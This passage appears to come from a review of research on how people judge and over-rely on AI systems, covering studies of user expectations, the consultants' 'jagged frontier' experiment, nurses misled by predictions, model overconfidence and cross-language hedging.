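Dates show more clearly which questions fall outside the training data. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models' answers to news questions from 2023 with their answers to questions from August to December 2025, after every tested model's training data ended. It tests the models without users. The right answer to a question such as "Who is the prime minister?" can also change between the two periods, so the shift isn't purely one of inputs.

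### Guessing where a model will succeed

People choose what to ask a chatbot, so they have to judge where it will succeed before they see an answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the rule people follow for revising their estimates the "human generalization function", and collected 18,972 examples of it across 79 kinds of task.

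For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's mind about whether it would get the other right. When people did revise their beliefs, they sometimes went wrong in understandable ways. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, one of the models in the study, got the arithmetic wrong after getting the economics right.

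To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small program to imitate people's revisions and checked its estimates against the models' actual answers. Let b be the estimated belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

which they average over many questions and scale to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α reflects how costly a wrong answer is. With α = 1, a person should use the model whenever b is at least 50%, and with α = 99 only when b is at least 99%.

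GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best at the 50% threshold (0.569, against 0.466 for the weakest model) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379, against 0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, so these scores imply that people would have given those questions a bit more than a 60% chance of a right answer, whichever model they were using. All eight models are several generations old, and the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

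One reason people guess badly may be that they expect an AI that does well on one task to do well on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found this expectation even among people who had seen evidence against it. Language models are often less consistent than that. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and knowledge of the subject did not explain the differences. People also expect a model to resemble them. When participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), their average predictions were closer to other people's choices than to the model's.

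A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), measured what people would pay to use an AI tool after watching it fail. In it, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

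| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the success rate times 50 cents. Four extra failures reduced the tool's expected value by 20 cents but reduced people's bids by only 6 cents. People bid too little throughout, perhaps because they disliked gambling or doubted that they could write a good prompt, and they undervalued the best tool most.

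Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, as *Human Learning about AI* would suggest. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment varied how hard the diagrams would be for a person, not how much they differed from the training data.

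Teaching people about a model's weaknesses can go wrong when they have to decide which lesson applies. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), users expected a model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. After lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses, they expected it to fail on only 3, probably because they had learned that it did well on sociology and took the moral questions to be sociology. People would have the same difficulty applying a lesson about unfamiliar requests, and nobody can list the topics the training data left out.

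Explanations from the model itself did little better in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). When 28 participants saw these explanations, their confidence that they could predict GPT-4's answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Using a model doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression of it either. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) told some people that a model was a cutting-edge flagship and others that the same model was older and weaker. The gap between the two groups' ratings narrowed with use but did not close. How much people's impressions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not detectably on how well they had done the task.

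### Professionals whose AI was wrong

The best-known experiment with professionals took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 of its consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. In their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, they call the boundary between what a model can and can't do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

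About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing an idea for a new shoe. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other half had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 got this case wrong when given the instructions and documents.

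| Recommending a brand | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (%) | 84.5 | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who had the introduction did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer found the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager would have had little chance of spotting the errors from the style of the reports.

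The brand case was hard for GPT-4, but nothing suggests that it was unlike the training data, which probably included many business cases. The consultants didn't answer the question before using the model, so we can't calculate how many changed a right answer to a wrong one. Some may have read the interviews less carefully because they had help. The result also comes from a single case and a model that is now more than three years old. A current model might solve the case, and the same consultants would then probably benefit from relying on that model.

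Nurses and nursing students have made similar mistakes with an AI that was not a language model. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assess ten past intensive-care patients. An algorithm predicted the percentage chance that each patient would need emergency attention, and participants rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant more concern for the emergencies and less for the other patients.

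*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by Morey, Rayo and Woods, reports that participants in their study did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Some versions of the tool also marked the data relevant to the patient's condition. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), these annotations had very little influence when a prediction was on the screen, even if the annotations didn't support the prediction.

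The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily on their own. By the rule for choosing between a person and a model, the nurses should have kept their own judgement in these cases, but misleading predictions led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers don't say whether the patients the algorithm misjudged differed from those in its training data.

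### Fluent and confident answers

Like classifiers, language models can be confident and wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often produce invented content in the same fluent, assertive style as facts. They also note that a system able to produce text on any subject can seem competent in all of them. The purpose of a court model whose only inputs are seven facts about a defendant is clearer.

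In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both the models' confidence and its effect on users. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen. All five models overestimated their accuracy by 20% to 60%. People were right on 66% of the questions, about as often as GPT-4o, and thought they were right on 70%.

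The models' stated confidence was less reliable when it was lower. When GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 stated 100% confidence, they were right only about 80% to 86% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points for every ten-point drop in stated confidence, so at 90% confidence they would be right only about 55% to 61% of the time. A user who treated 90% as only slightly less certain than 100% would greatly overestimate the models' accuracy.

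In a second experiment, people answered, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. Seeing the model's confidence as well did not make them significantly more accurate.

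Nearly all of the change came from people who had been unsure, which fits the idea that self-doubt leads people to rely on a model. They gained 8.6 points of accuracy from seeing only the model's answer. These gains depended on people and models being unsure about different questions; the correlation between their confidence was only 0.08. Sun and colleagues calculate that if both had been unsure about the same questions, as they might be on unfamiliar ones, the answers would have improved unsure people's accuracy less, while still making them more overconfident.

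All of the questions were new to the models, so the experiment can't show whether people rely on a model differently when its training data included similar questions.

People may accept a chatbot's wrong answer even when the question is not hard for the model. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and, in some conditions, an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly, so its errors were not caused by difficult problems or by inputs unlike its training data. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback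 did not eliminate the pattern.

Better confidence signals would only partly help. A model's confidence can reflect roughly how often it is wrong without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one typically has the higher confidence 70% to 85% of the time. In the paper's simulation, where this figure was 71%, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, such a model would decline about 62 and answer 38, getting 36 right.

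### Language as a stand-in for distance

The closest thing to a test of distance from the training data is a comparison between languages. Language models are generally trained on much more English than other text, so a question in another language may be further from their training data. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o answered 81% correctly in English and 76% to 78% in the other languages. Of its most strongly worded answers in English, 11% were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

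The researchers then showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They often relied on confidently worded replies in every language, and they were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, which might have protected users, but this was cancelled out because people disregarded the hedges more often.

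This comes close to the pattern in *You'd Better Stop!*, since accuracy was lower outside English and people did not become correspondingly careful. However, participants saw only the opening words of a reply, not the answer, so the experiment measured their response to the wording. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, which gives them reason enough to take a hedge less seriously. Language is also a poor measure of how far an input is from the training data. Both Llama models in the study did worse in German, which they officially support, than in Japanese and Mandarin, which they don't.

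To test this directly, researchers would need a model whose training data they can search, or one they have trained themselves. They could then choose some requests that resemble the training data and some that don't, with the model equally accurate on both, and record people's answers before and after they see its reply. If people switched to the model's answer more often on the unfamiliar requests, a difference in its accuracy could not be the reason. The two sets of requests would also have to be equally hard for people, who might otherwise switch more often just because they were less sure of their own answers.
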